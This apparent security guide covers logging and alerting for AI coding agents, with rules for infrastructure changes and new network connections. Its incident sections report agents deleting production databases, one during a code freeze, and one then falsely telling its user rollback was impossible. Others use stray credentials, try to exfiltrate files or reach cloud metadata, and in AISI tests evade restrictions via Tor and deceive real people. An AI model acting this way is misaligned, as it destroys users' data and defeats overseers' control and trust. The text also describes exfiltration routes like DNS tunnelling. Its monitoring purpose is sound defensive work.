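The agent's summary of its work doesn't count as a protected record, wherever the company stores it. A model writes the summary from the text it has seen, which may not include what an install script did in the background. Hidden instructions that hijack the session can also alter the summary. A summary such as "I added the export button and all tests pass" may be accurate but leave out a new storage bucket. An analyst can use the summary to decide what to look for, then check the logs to find out what happened.

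A model's reasoning can be better evidence of why it acted. Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic found full reasoning records highly informative when it investigated incidents involving its own models. AISI had only summaries from the models' providers, and warned that these may be less faithful than the original reasoning. Companies that use Claude Code have less evidence still, because even its most detailed export removes Claude's extended thinking.

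### Secrets and personal data in the logs

The most informative logs are also the riskiest to keep. If the agent reads a file of passwords, or a command prints an access key, Claude Code writes those passwords or that key into the transcript. In the export task, the agent might test its query by printing the first 20 rows, which would put 20 customers' details in the transcript. Anyone who can read the transcripts may see data they couldn't open in the original system.

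Anthropic's defaults avoid some of this by leaving prompts, commands and responses out of the export, but that also removes the commands an analyst needs. Claude Code's settings allow a reasonable compromise, which is to record commands and file paths but not file contents or command output. Commands can still contain passwords, so the company needs to filter out known credential formats before it stores the log. If the filter finds a working key, someone should replace it, because the old key may still be in the plain-text transcript on the laptop.

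When a company turns on prompt logging, Claude Code writes the developer's prompt into two fields of the same event, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a filter that removes only `prompt` leaves the whole prompt in the log.

Access to these records also needs rules. A SOC analyst may need to see every command, but few people need to read full conversations, which can include a developer's remarks about colleagues or health. A company could store conversations separately, require a reason for opening one, and log who opened it. Developers should know what their employer collects, especially because Claude Code's events can include their email addresses.

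Deleting logs early reduces the exposure, but may destroy evidence that is needed months later. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs in July 2026 and found that its models had reached the production systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, and none of the three organisations had noticed. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that relied on them could not have found an incident that old.

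The default retention periods also differ between logs. GitHub's interface for downloading Copilot sessions covers only 48 hours, while AWS's event history covers 90 days and GitHub's audit log covers 180. All three fall short of the six months that the NCSC recommends for important logs, though the audit log does so by a few days at most. Unless the company copies the entries elsewhere, the four lines about the storage bucket would disappear one at a time, starting with the ones that explain it. Lowenstein Sandler suggests testing this in advance by picking one agent task and checking whether the records alone show its instructions, credentials, outside contacts and approvals, and which of those records would still exist 90 days later.

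### Two working designs

GitHub's Agentic Workflows run coding agents automatically inside GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that their security design, which dates from March 2026, assumes an agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't. Each agent therefore runs in its own container (a sealed-off environment) without access to passwords or keys.

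The agent can reach the outside world only through components that run separately. Internet traffic goes through a firewall, which logs destinations. Requests to the language model go through a proxy that holds the model key, and tool calls go through a gateway that holds the tools' credentials. Because these components keep their own logs, an agent that took control of its container couldn't rewrite the record of where it had connected. GitHub also logs some activity inside the container, such as reads of environment variables, but a hijacked agent would have a better chance of interfering with those logs.

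The agent can't write directly to GitHub either. It submits proposed comments, issues and pull requests to a holding area. After it exits, automated checks remove secrets, reject types of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, and enforce limits such as three pull requests per run. This gives the company a record of each proposed change while there is still time to stop it. The design suits jobs that run unattended on GitHub's servers. A company would have to build the containers and proxies itself to get the same protection on laptops.

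Google's design monitors the agent from within its environment and keeps much less data. The *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service for agents hosted on Google's platform. A watcher process collects information about programs, scripts and code libraries while the agent runs, and a language-analysis model checks Bash and Python scripts for malicious code. A second group of detectors reads cloud audit logs and the agent's output. One raises a high-severity finding if an agent exports a database to a public storage bucket. The detectors were still in preview.

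If the watcher finds no incident, the service stores nothing. This limits the privacy risk but makes later investigation harder. If a package turns out to be malicious months after an agent ran it, GitHub's design could provide a record of the connections it made, provided the company kept the logs. Google's watcher would have no record unless it had flagged the activity as suspicious at the time, although separate cloud audit logs might help.

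The watcher can also take up to a minute to start. An agent working at the pace Sysdig recorded, five commands in 10 seconds, could run about 30 commands in that time. Some detectors also fit coding agents poorly. One flags compilers, the programs that turn source code into software, when they start inside the agent's container. That would be strange for a customer-service agent, but a coding agent may run compilers many times a day.

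### Separating a company's agents from an intruder's

Attackers now use agents too, and their activity can look like a coding agent's. In December 2026 the AI search company Perplexity disclosed that an autonomous agent had spent two weeks trying to steal the company's cloud credentials. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that every attempt on Perplexity failed. Perplexity's own agent platform detected the probing in application logs and alerted the security team.

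The intruder guessed at the names of configuration files in Perplexity's Amazon storage, and CloudTrail recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours. One of the files it looked for was `.aws/credentials`, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). A company's coding agent might look for the same file after a login error. The intruder also based new attempts on 19 of its 37 recorded failed approaches, and coding agents also often keep trying when a command fails. CloudTrail classes lookups of individual files as data events, so a company using its default settings would probably have had no record of them.

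The scale of the attack made it easier to recognise. At its peak, the intruder sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes from newly created accounts. But the intruder used more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, and The Hacker News reports that no single account showed the full extent of the probing, so an alert that counted requests per account would have underestimated it. Defenders can set aside the known activity of their company's own agents and examine the rest across all accounts if those agents have identities and session numbers. If the agents use developers' accounts, defenders first have to work out which of the unusual requests came from the agents.

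Even after a company has identified its own agents, it can't assume that every action logged under their names is safe. The intruding agent found a customer's access token in deleted code history at one of the two other companies it attacked. The token still worked, and Markovic reports that the agent used it to take administrative control of the customer's workspace. An intruder who stole a coding agent's credentials would likewise appear in the cloud log under that agent's name.

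The agent's session log can reveal that its credentials have been stolen. If the cloud log shows the agent creating a storage bucket, the session log should contain a session that ran the command. If it doesn't, either the logging has failed or someone else is using the agent's credentials, and the company should raise an alert in both cases. This check has to wait several minutes for CloudTrail's entry to arrive, and it works only if the company has given the agent its own identity.

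## Alerts on infrastructure changes

Alerts on infrastructure changes cover cases where an agent creates, changes or deletes servers, databases, storage, network rules or cloud permissions. They should also cover changes to deployment pipelines (automated processes that test and release code) and to logging, because an agent with enough permissions can delete an audit log as easily as it can delete a server.

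Infrastructure changes differ in how soon they do harm. Deleting a database stops the service at once, and customers may notice before the security team does. Opening a database's port to the internet breaks nothing, so the change can go unnoticed until an outsider finds it. Widening a role's permissions has no effect until someone uses the new permissions. An alert that arrives ten minutes late is therefore more useful for an open port or an overly broad role than for a deleted database.

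Creating infrastructure can be costly too. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed 547 reported incidents involving coding agents. Data loss occurred in 31.1% of them, and 48 caused direct financial loss, in some cases because agents had set up expensive cloud services. People are more likely to report serious incidents, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause such losses in ordinary sessions.

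An alert can fire before the change, from a rule that reads the plan produced from infrastructure as code, or after it, from a rule that reads the control-plane log. On AWS, the signs to look for include these:

| Change | Main harm | Sign in the plan | Call in the control-plane log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or replacing a database | Loss of service and data | A "delete" action on a database | `DeleteDBInstance` |
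| Opening a port to everyone | Exposure to the internet | The address range `0.0.0.0/0` | `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` |
| Making a storage bucket public | Exposure to the internet | A bucket policy that admits anyone | `PutBucketPolicy` |
| Giving a role more rights | Wider permissions | Any change to a role or its policies | `AttachRolePolicy`, `PutRolePolicy` |
| Stopping the audit log | Later changes go unseen | A "delete" action on the log | `StopLogging`, `DeleteTrail` |

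### Before the change: a rule that reads the plan

Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool, normally works in two steps. The `plan` command compares the code with Terraform's record of what exists (its state) and lists the actions needed to make them match. The `apply` command carries out those actions. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains how to save a plan and convert it to JSON, a structured text format that a rule can read.

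Suppose the agent working on the CSV export notices that the customer database isn't encrypted and turns encryption on. It also opens the database's port so that a test on the laptop can connect. Each edit takes a few lines. But Terraform can't change that encryption setting on an existing database, so it plans to delete the database and create a new, empty one. The relevant part of the plan, shortened, looks like this:

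```
"resource_changes": [
  { "address": "aws_db_instance.customers",
    "type": "aws_db_instance",
    "change": { "actions": ["delete", "create"],
                "before": { "storage_encrypted": false },
                "after":  { "storage_encrypted": true } },
    "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update" },
  { "address": "aws_security_group_rule.db_access",
    "type": "aws_security_group_rule",
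    "change": { "actions": ["create"],
                "before": null,
                "after": { "type": "ingress",
                           "from_port": 5432, "to_port": 5432,
                           "cidr_blocks": ["0.0.0.0/0"] } } }
]
```

A reviewer who reads only the code sees `false` become `true`. The plan shows the deletion. Some replacements create the new resource before deleting the old one, but "delete" appears among the actions either way, so a rule that searches for that word catches both orders as well as plain deletions. In the second entry, `0.0.0.0/0` means every IPv4 address on the internet. In plain language, the rule could be:

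```
CRITICAL if  type is a database or storage bucket
             and actions contains "delete"

HIGH     if  actions is not "no-op"
             and type is aws_security_group_rule
             and after.type is "ingress"
             and after.cidr_blocks contains "0.0.0.0/0"
```

The "no-op" condition matters because Terraform lists every resource in the code, including those it will leave alone. Without it, a public website's open port would raise an alert on every plan. The rule would produce something like this:

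```
CRITICAL  plan held until a second person approves it
session 4417 (coding agent), owner t.hall

1  aws_db_instance.customers           delete, then create
   storage_encrypted cannot change on an existing database
2  aws_security_group_rule.db_access   create
   opens port 5432 to every internet address
```

The explanation under the first item comes from `action_reason`. HashiCorp warns that these reasons are only display hints and may change, so the rule should depend on `actions`. The reasons still help whoever reads the alert. For example, `delete_because_no_resource_config` means that Terraform found no code for the resource, which happens when an agent removes the lines that describe a database.

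The plan doesn't include the session number or owner, so the pipeline has to add them. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial for a free rule engine, shows how to pass the user's name to a rule along with the plan. A company could then apply stricter limits to agents than to its platform team.

The tutorial's own rule adds up points for the whole plan. Deleting a group of automatically managed servers scores 100 points, creating one scores 10, and creating a single server scores 1. Plans below 30 points can go ahead without review unless they change permissions. The score catches many small changes that add up to a large one, but the example would leave serious gaps if a company copied it unchanged. Databases have no weight, so deleting one scores zero. The permissions check looks for the exact resource type `aws_iam`, but real types have longer names such as `aws_iam_role`, so it would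 never match. Before relying on a rule like this, a company should test it on a plan that deletes a database and another that widens a role's permissions.

Some values don't exist until Terraform applies the plan, so the plan marks them as unknown. If an address range depends on a resource that Terraform hasn't created yet, the rule can't check whether the port will be open to everyone. For network rules and permissions, it is safer to treat an unknown value as a reason for review. The example rule also misses IPv6 addresses, which Terraform keeps in a separate field.

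A rule can stop the plan or only add a warning to it. Spacelift runs Terraform for its customers, and its *Plan policy* calls these options "deny" and "warn" and requires a message with each. Deleting a production database should stop the plan, while a new private storage bucket probably needs only a warning. With either option, the agent can bypass the rule if its credentials let it run `apply` from the laptop, so only the pipeline should have credentials that can change production.

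### After the change: the control-plane log and drift

An agent that calls the cloud provider directly produces no plan, but a rule on the control-plane log can still detect the change, usually a few minutes later. In the example, the rule would find `DeleteDBInstance` and `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`. If the pipeline applied the plan, the log would show both calls under the pipeline's identity rather than the agent's.

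Approved changes produce the same calls as unapproved ones, so an alert on every call would mostly report routine deployments. Drift detection avoids many of these alerts by finding live changes that have no matching approved plan. Terraform does part of this when it makes a plan, by comparing live resources with its saved state and listing the differences under `resource_drift`. The list has the same format as planned changes, so one rule can check both. A company can run a plan every hour without applying it, and raise an alert if a port has opened or a role has gained permissions since the last approved change.

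Terraform detects drift only in the resources recorded in its state, so it doesn't report a new bucket that an agent creates from the command line. To find the bucket, a company has to compare the control-plane log with its approved plans. For each create, change or delete call, an alert rule checks whether the pipeline was applying an approved plan that names the same resource at the time, and raises an alert if not. The rule needs exceptions for servers that the cloud provider adds automatically under heavy load and for emergency repairs, which someone should record in the code afterwards.

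Switching off logging should always raise an alert. Companies rarely have a good reason to do it, so the rule will produce few false alarms, and every other rule in this class depends on the log. CloudTrail records the `StopLogging` call, but that may be the last entry in the company's copy of the log, so the alert has to go to a system that the agent's account can't change. The rule should also cover changes that weaken the log without stopping it, such as excluding some types of event, shortening the retention period or deleting the bucket that stores the entries.

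### Changes to permissions and pipelines

A permission change may be a single line among dozens in a plan or control-plane log. The most serious changes let a role perform any action, let an outside account use the role, or extend the agent's own role. An extension of the agent's own role should raise an alert even if the new permission looks minor, because an agent that can extend its own permissions has no fixed limit on what it can do.

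A deployment pipeline often holds stronger credentials than any developer, and anyone who can change its configuration can use those credentials indirectly. In the export task, the agent might remove a slow approval step that blocks its test deployment. The cloud log would not record the removal, so alerts on pipelines depend on the code host. These alerts should fire when an agent edits a file that defines a pipeline, or when someone relaxes the rules that protect the main branch.

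Some pipeline settings are in neither place. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can apply successful plans automatically, without human review. HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies* includes a rule that rejects any run with that setting on. Without such a rule, an agent or a hurried developer could turn the setting on once and remove the review from every later change.

### Documented cases

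The best-known case involved Replit, a service that builds and hosts software with an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) recount in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent deleted the production database anyway. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked.

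Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this should never be possible. The agent could write to live data while it was still building the application. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

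In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage after engineers let it make changes without oversight, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review its work. Amazon disputes the report. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It also says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The two accounts are compatible, since a misconfigured role could explain how the agent was able to delete the system. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

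The second report was about Amazon's shopping site, which had several outages in early March 2026. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, an outage on 2 March reportedly led to 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. A briefing note quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. Fortune (2026) adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting the note was for.

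Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user error spread too far. That is hard to reconcile with its own description of the bad advice, but the public evidence doesn't support blaming the outages on coding agents.

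Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day reset in which changes to 335 critical systems needed two reviews. Both statements can be true if the reviews applied whether or not AI was involved.

The clearest account of an agent destroying infrastructure is *How I Dropped Our Production Database* by alexeyondata, who owns the data engineering course site DataTalks.Club. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code was setting up a second website in the same AWS environment as the course platform. The agent had advised keeping the two separate, but sharing an environment saved $5 to $10 a month. Terraform's state file was still on an old computer, so the plan listed many resources to create, as if nothing existed. The owner noticed and stopped the run partway through.

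While the agent was deleting the duplicates, the owner copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. The owner thought this sounded logical and let the agent run it. The command deleted the database, its automated snapshots, the network and the servers. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows. AWS found a snapshot that the owner couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours later.

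In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a task in the test environment, searched for another token and found one in an unrelated file. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete storage. With a single call, the agent used it to delete the live database's storage volume at the hosting company Railway, along with the backups on that volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

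The founder blamed Railway's design more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway, which recovered the data, largely accepted this criticism. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had the widest access available and that the process for creating it didn't make the narrower options obvious.

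These alerts might have fired in each case:

| Case | Before the damage | After the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Any attempt to write to production during the freeze | Deletion in the database's own audit log |
| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | A request to delete a live system without a second reviewer | Delete calls in the control-plane log |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A plan to create everything again; a destroy plan that names the live database | `DeleteDBInstance` |
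| Amazon shopping site, March 2026 | Nothing from an agent's actions, since an engineer followed its advice; possibly a rule that covers people's changes too | Monitoring of errors and lost orders |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A call from a test session to the production hosting service | The volume deletion in Railway's records, if customers receive them |

The Replit case shows a gap in both kinds of rule. If an agent deletes data with ordinary database commands, no infrastructure plan exists and the cloud control plane isn't involved, so a company also needs the database's audit log or a record of the agent's tool calls. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes comparing each destructive tool call with a record of the user's consent. According to the paper, this check would have flagged the Replit deletion if the provider had labelled the database tool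 as destructive and recorded its use.

### Whether an alert after a deletion is too late

An alert can't restore a deleted database. At PocketOS, a single call did all the damage before any analyst could have read an alert. Alerts are more useful when an agent opens a port or widens a role's permissions, because someone can reverse the change before anyone uses it. Even after a deletion, an alert can help prevent further damage. Abdelwahab notes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, and sometimes adds to the damage while trying to repair it.

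A late alert can help save the data only if the company has already set up a way to undo the deletion. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted them immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. An alert that arrives five minutes after a deletion now leaves nearly two days to undo it.

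Backups have the same effect if the agent can't reach them. Kaya and colleagues point out that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the data was recovered from a layer the agent couldn't reach. They also ran scripted mistakes against four types of database and recovered every protected row using the minimum backups that the vendors document. The test involved no AI model, so the result doesn't depend on which agent makes the mistake. But on two of the four databases, an administrator account that the mistake had created survived the restore, so a company still has to check for permission changes after restoring its data.

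Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook another company's production database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data. The owner of DataTalks.Club now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night an automated job restores one and runs a query on it to check that it works.

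Requiring approval for destructive actions can prevent the deletion only if the person can see what they are approving. The owner of DataTalks.Club saw `terraform destroy` and thought it referred to the duplicates. A request that named the live database would have been much harder to misread. The approval should also apply to one saved plan, because running `apply` without it creates a new plan that may contain different changes.

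Approvals work best when they are rare. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team whose agents ran two commands that deleted tables in production. Both tables were temporary, the deletions were part of the task, and nobody lost any data. An analyst could close both alerts as harmless, but nothing would have stopped the same agents from deleting a table that mattered. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, recommend making production access read-only by default, granting temporary write access when a task needs it, and requiring an extra approval before any change to the structure of a production database.

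Separating development from production removes many of these decisions, because the agent can't reach production resources to delete them. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance advises keeping production secrets strictly separate and protecting the main branch from unchecked changes. *Securing AI in Software Engineering* (2026), a guide by a cloud security company, suggests giving agents their own account, with read access to test systems only and an explicit ban on deleting resources or changing permissions. It also recommends hiding Terraform's state files from agents, which would have made the DataTalks.Club mistake less likely.

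Narrower permissions help less if they still allow the agent to delete individual records. Kaya and colleagues gave six small AI models database tasks that contained hazards, both with broader permissions and with those that vendors recommend for applications. On four of the eight database systems where they could compare the two, the loss of original records hardly changed. The restricted agents could no longer drop whole tables, but they could still delete rows, and some did so because they followed instructions hidden in the data.

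The separation also fails if production credentials are left in the development environment. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, an agent found an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in a table and used it, usually after the database had refused a request. That is a small share, and larger models may behave differently, but the agent at PocketOS did something similar with a token in a forgotten file. The company should raise an alert as soon as a development session logs in with a production credential, before the agent changes anything.

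## Alerts on new network connections

When a coding agent contacts a server for the first time, the connection can carry data out, bring instructions or code in, or affect people who never agreed to deal with the agent. An alert on new connections reports that first contact and gives the company another chance to catch an agent that has found a forgotten token.

Developers' machines often hold passwords, SSH keys and source code, all of which NVIDIA lists as targets in its security advice for agents. Even an agent with read-only permissions can leak this data. Heaton explains that hidden instructions can make the agent put private data into the next web address it visits. In the CSV export task, the agent might look up an error message on a help site and include a customer's email address in the search. The site's owner could then read the email address in the site's logs.

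An outgoing connection can also let an attacker in. In a reverse shell, one of NVIDIA's examples, a program on the laptop connects to the attacker's server, and the attacker sends commands back over that connection. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop this, because the laptop opened the connection. A new server may also supply hostile text or code, including malicious packages.

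An agent's network connections can also affect people outside the company. Heaton points out that just fetching a page can trigger a confirmation or a password reset. An agent that opens every link in a support ticket might confirm the cancellation of a customer's order.

### What counts as new

A connection is new if its combination of destination, port and process is not on the allowlist and has not appeared for the same agent or repository within a set period, such as 30 days. The destination is the server's name, or its IP address if the log has no name. The port is a number that identifies a service on the server, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic or 22 for remote logins. The process is the program that opened the connection.

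The process that opens a connection matters because an unexpected process can connect to a familiar destination. For example, `git` may contact the company's code host all day, but the install script of a CSV library has no obvious reason to.

A company also has to decide whose history to use. A repository's history fills up quickly, since every agent that works on the code adds to it. An agent's own history works better if the agent does one narrow job across many repositories. With a repository's history, the rule could be:

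```
for each outbound connection from an agent session:

    key = (destination, port, process)

    if destination is on the list of known bad destinations
        alert HIGH
    else if key is on the allowlist
        record only
    else if key is in the repository's history for the last 30 days
        record only
    else
        alert NEW
        add key to the history only if a person
        closes the alert as harmless
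```

The last step prevents an attacker's server from being treated as known after one connection. If the rule added every connection to the history automatically, an agent could send the server a small test file, raise one alert, and then send the whole customer list without raising another.

Suppose the agent uploads its test export to an online CSV checker. The alert might look like this, with invented details:

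```
NEW CONNECTION  session 4417 (coding agent), owner t.hall
destination     csv-checker.example, port 443
process         curl, started by claude
sent            2.3 MB
history         no contact from repository acme-admin in 30 days
```

The amount sent is the most urgent detail, because 2.3 MB is enough for a long customer list.

Alerts that identify programs only by process name can miss new connections, because much of what an agent runs goes through general-purpose programs such as Python and Node.js. Once one Python script has contacted a server, any other Python script can contact it without an alert. Also checking the script's path fixes this but produces more alerts. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, recommends watching these programs for unexpected connections, and watching for sandboxed processes that start shells or network tools.

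### Where the rule fails

On its first day the rule has no history, so almost every connection that isn't on the allowlist raises an alert. A company could let the rule record connections for two weeks before switching on the alerts. But if an agent contacts a malicious server during those two weeks, the rule will treat that server as normal, so someone should check the learned list before the alerts start. The check for known bad destinations needs no history and can run from the first day.

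If an agent starts in a fresh container for every task, every destination looks new at the start of each task unless the company keeps the connection history outside the container. With a 30-day history, a service that the team uses once a quarter triggers an alert on every visit. A one-year history avoids this, but destinations that nobody uses any more remain trusted, and a lapsed web domain can pass to a new owner.

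Large hosting networks serve thousands of unrelated websites from the same IP addresses and move sites between them, so an address is a poor guide to who owns a site. A rule based on addresses will raise alerts when a familiar site moves, and may miss a hostile site that shares an address with a familiar one. Server names are better, but customers of a cloud storage service can share part of a name. An allowlist that permits every name ending in `amazonaws.com` so that the agent can reach the company's export bucket also permits an attacker's bucket. The list should name the company's own bucket.

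The hardest cases are permitted sites that can also receive data. An agent must connect to the code host to fetch code, but it can also use that connection to publish a file, open a public repository or write a comment.

A proxy that can parse the service's requests allows more precise control than a rule that checks only destinations. It could let the agent download from any public repository but hold uploads to accounts outside the company until a person approves them. The company can also limit what the agent can do on a permitted site by controlling its credentials. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests a proxy that adds credentials to requests without exposing them to the agent. If the proxy adds only the company's credentials and removes any others, the agent can't log in to an attacker's account on the same site.

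### What each log shows about an encrypted connection

Most web traffic is encrypted, so the information in an alert depends on where the company measures the traffic. DNS logs record each request to turn a server's name into a numeric address. Flow logs summarise the traffic between addresses on a cloud provider's network.

| Measuring point | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | The server's name, the time and the machine that asked | Whether a connection followed; how much data left; connections made straight to a numeric address |
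| Proxy without decryption | The server's name, the port, the time and the amount sent | The page, the contents and usually the program |
| Proxy with decryption | All of the above, plus the full web address and the contents | Traffic that avoids the proxy; programs that reject the proxy's certificate |
| Host process records | The program, what started it, the numeric address and the port | The contents and often the server's name |
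| Cloud flow logs | The numeric addresses, the ports, the amount sent and whether the network allowed it | The server's name, the program and the contents; anything on a laptop outside the cloud network |

For the CSV checker, the name lookup would show the name `csv-checker.example` but not the size of the upload. The process record would show that `curl` made the connection, and the proxy would show that 2.3 MB was sent. Only a proxy that decrypts traffic, or a copy of the uploaded file, could show whether the export contained real customer data. The rule needs the name, the port and the process, so in practice a company has to combine proxy logs with process records, matching them by session number.

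Decrypting traffic exposes every password and customer record in it to the proxy, whose logs then need the same protection as full agent transcripts. To limit this exposure, a company could decrypt only traffic to unfamiliar sites and to sites that accept uploads.

DNS lookups can themselves carry data out. An agent can put part of a secret at the front of a domain name, as in `part1-of-key.attacker.example`, and the lookup will reach the server that the attacker runs for that domain. The agent doesn't need to open a web connection, so the web proxy records nothing. The company should send all lookups through its own DNS server and watch for long or random-looking names.

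Connections that bypass the proxy should trigger a separate alert. If every approved route goes through the proxy, a program that tries to connect directly is either misconfigured or trying to conceal its traffic.

### The NCSC's four levels of network restriction

The NCSC's August advice sets out four levels of network restriction, which Heaton lists in full. The first two columns below come from that list, and the others follow from how the alert rule works.

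| Level | What the agent can reach | How many alerts to expect | What an alert means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Many, especially in a new repository | The agent went somewhere unfamiliar, and anything it sent has gone |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Some at first, then fewer as the list improves | The agent tried to reach something off the list and failed, or used an approved site in an unusual way |
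| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | Few | A program tried to make a connection that the task shouldn't need |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs inside the sandbox | Almost none | A failed attempt needs an explanation, and a successful one means the sandbox has failed |

At level 1, the analyst investigates a connection after it has been made. At level 2, the network blocks the connection first, so the analyst can investigate without having to hurry to stop an upload. Some blocked connections will be ones the agent needs, for example to a documentation site that nobody thought to put on the list. Most coding agents belong at level 2 under the NCSC's advice to allow only the destinations a task needs. The CSV task would need the model provider, the code host, a package registry and the company's own cloud services.

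OpenAI's Codex CLI is a coding agent that can move between levels. According to Vaughan (2026), its default sandbox uses the operating system to block commands from opening network connections. That is close to level 3, since the agent can still reach its model. An administrator can then allow specific sites, such as GitHub's API and the npm package registry, and a proxy blocks the rest. Changes to that list belong with the infrastructure alerts, because an agent that can add sites to it can undo the restriction.

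Level 3 still leaves one route for data to get out. The agent normally sends some of what it reads to the model provider. If it also has an attacker's key for the same provider, it may be able to upload files to the attacker's account there, and the destination will look normal. A proxy that always uses the company's key closes that route. At level 4 the log should be empty, but it could also be empty because the monitoring has stopped. Security Arsenal suggests regularly running a program inside the sandbox that tries to reach a server the company controls. If the program connects, the system alerts a person.

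A refused connection can reveal a problem even if no data leaves. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported on a test in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route out.

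Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, found this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million agent turns a week could see up to 100 such calls. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. An analyst who tried to reproduce the alert would probably have seen nothing wrong and might have closed it as a glitch. The record of the refused attempt therefore matters more than a second run.

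Cohere also gave the model the start of its own command and sampled hundreds of ways it might continue. In 23% to 36% of these continuations, the model tried to contact 169.254.169.254. Cloud servers use this address to fetch information about themselves, which can include temporary credentials. The request never reaches the internet, so an internet proxy may not record it, but host process records can include the connection. Few coding tasks need this address, so a company can treat it as a known bad destination for agents and make exceptions where necessary.

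### The AI Security Institute incident

AISI tests what AI models can do in cyber attacks by setting them challenges on simulated networks. In July 2026 it was running agents at what the NCSC calls level 1, in an exercise that compared an existing network with a new one. The exercise used seven models over 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

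AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. These actions helped prompt the NCSC's August advice. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Besides the failed attack on an open-source project, the agents deceived real people about who they were and left messages intended to influence other AI agents. There was no known real-world harm.

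On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the harmful code it had proposed. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared a security incident, ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Over the following days, staff checked all the runs with automated scans and manual review, and found the rest of the 19 actions.

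The response was fast, but the alert took three days because AISI relied on general monitoring, which caught the traffic only after it had occurred.

The alert also depended on the agent's choice to use Tor, which it made to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Much of the harmful activity took place on GitHub itself, a site that developers use every day. Without those restrictions, the agent might have had no reason to use Tor, and the alert might never have fired. A rule for new destinations could have fired earlier, for example when the agent began using an online file-transfer service. But these agents had permission to search the internet for tools, so that alert would have arrived among many harmless ones.

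Vaughan argues, probably correctly, that Codex CLI's default sandbox would have blocked the connection to Tor. But if an administrator had allowed access to GitHub's interface, as in Vaughan's example, an agent with a GitHub account could still have proposed the harmful code. To catch that, an alert would have to be based on what the agent did on GitHub, such as contributing to a project unrelated to its task.

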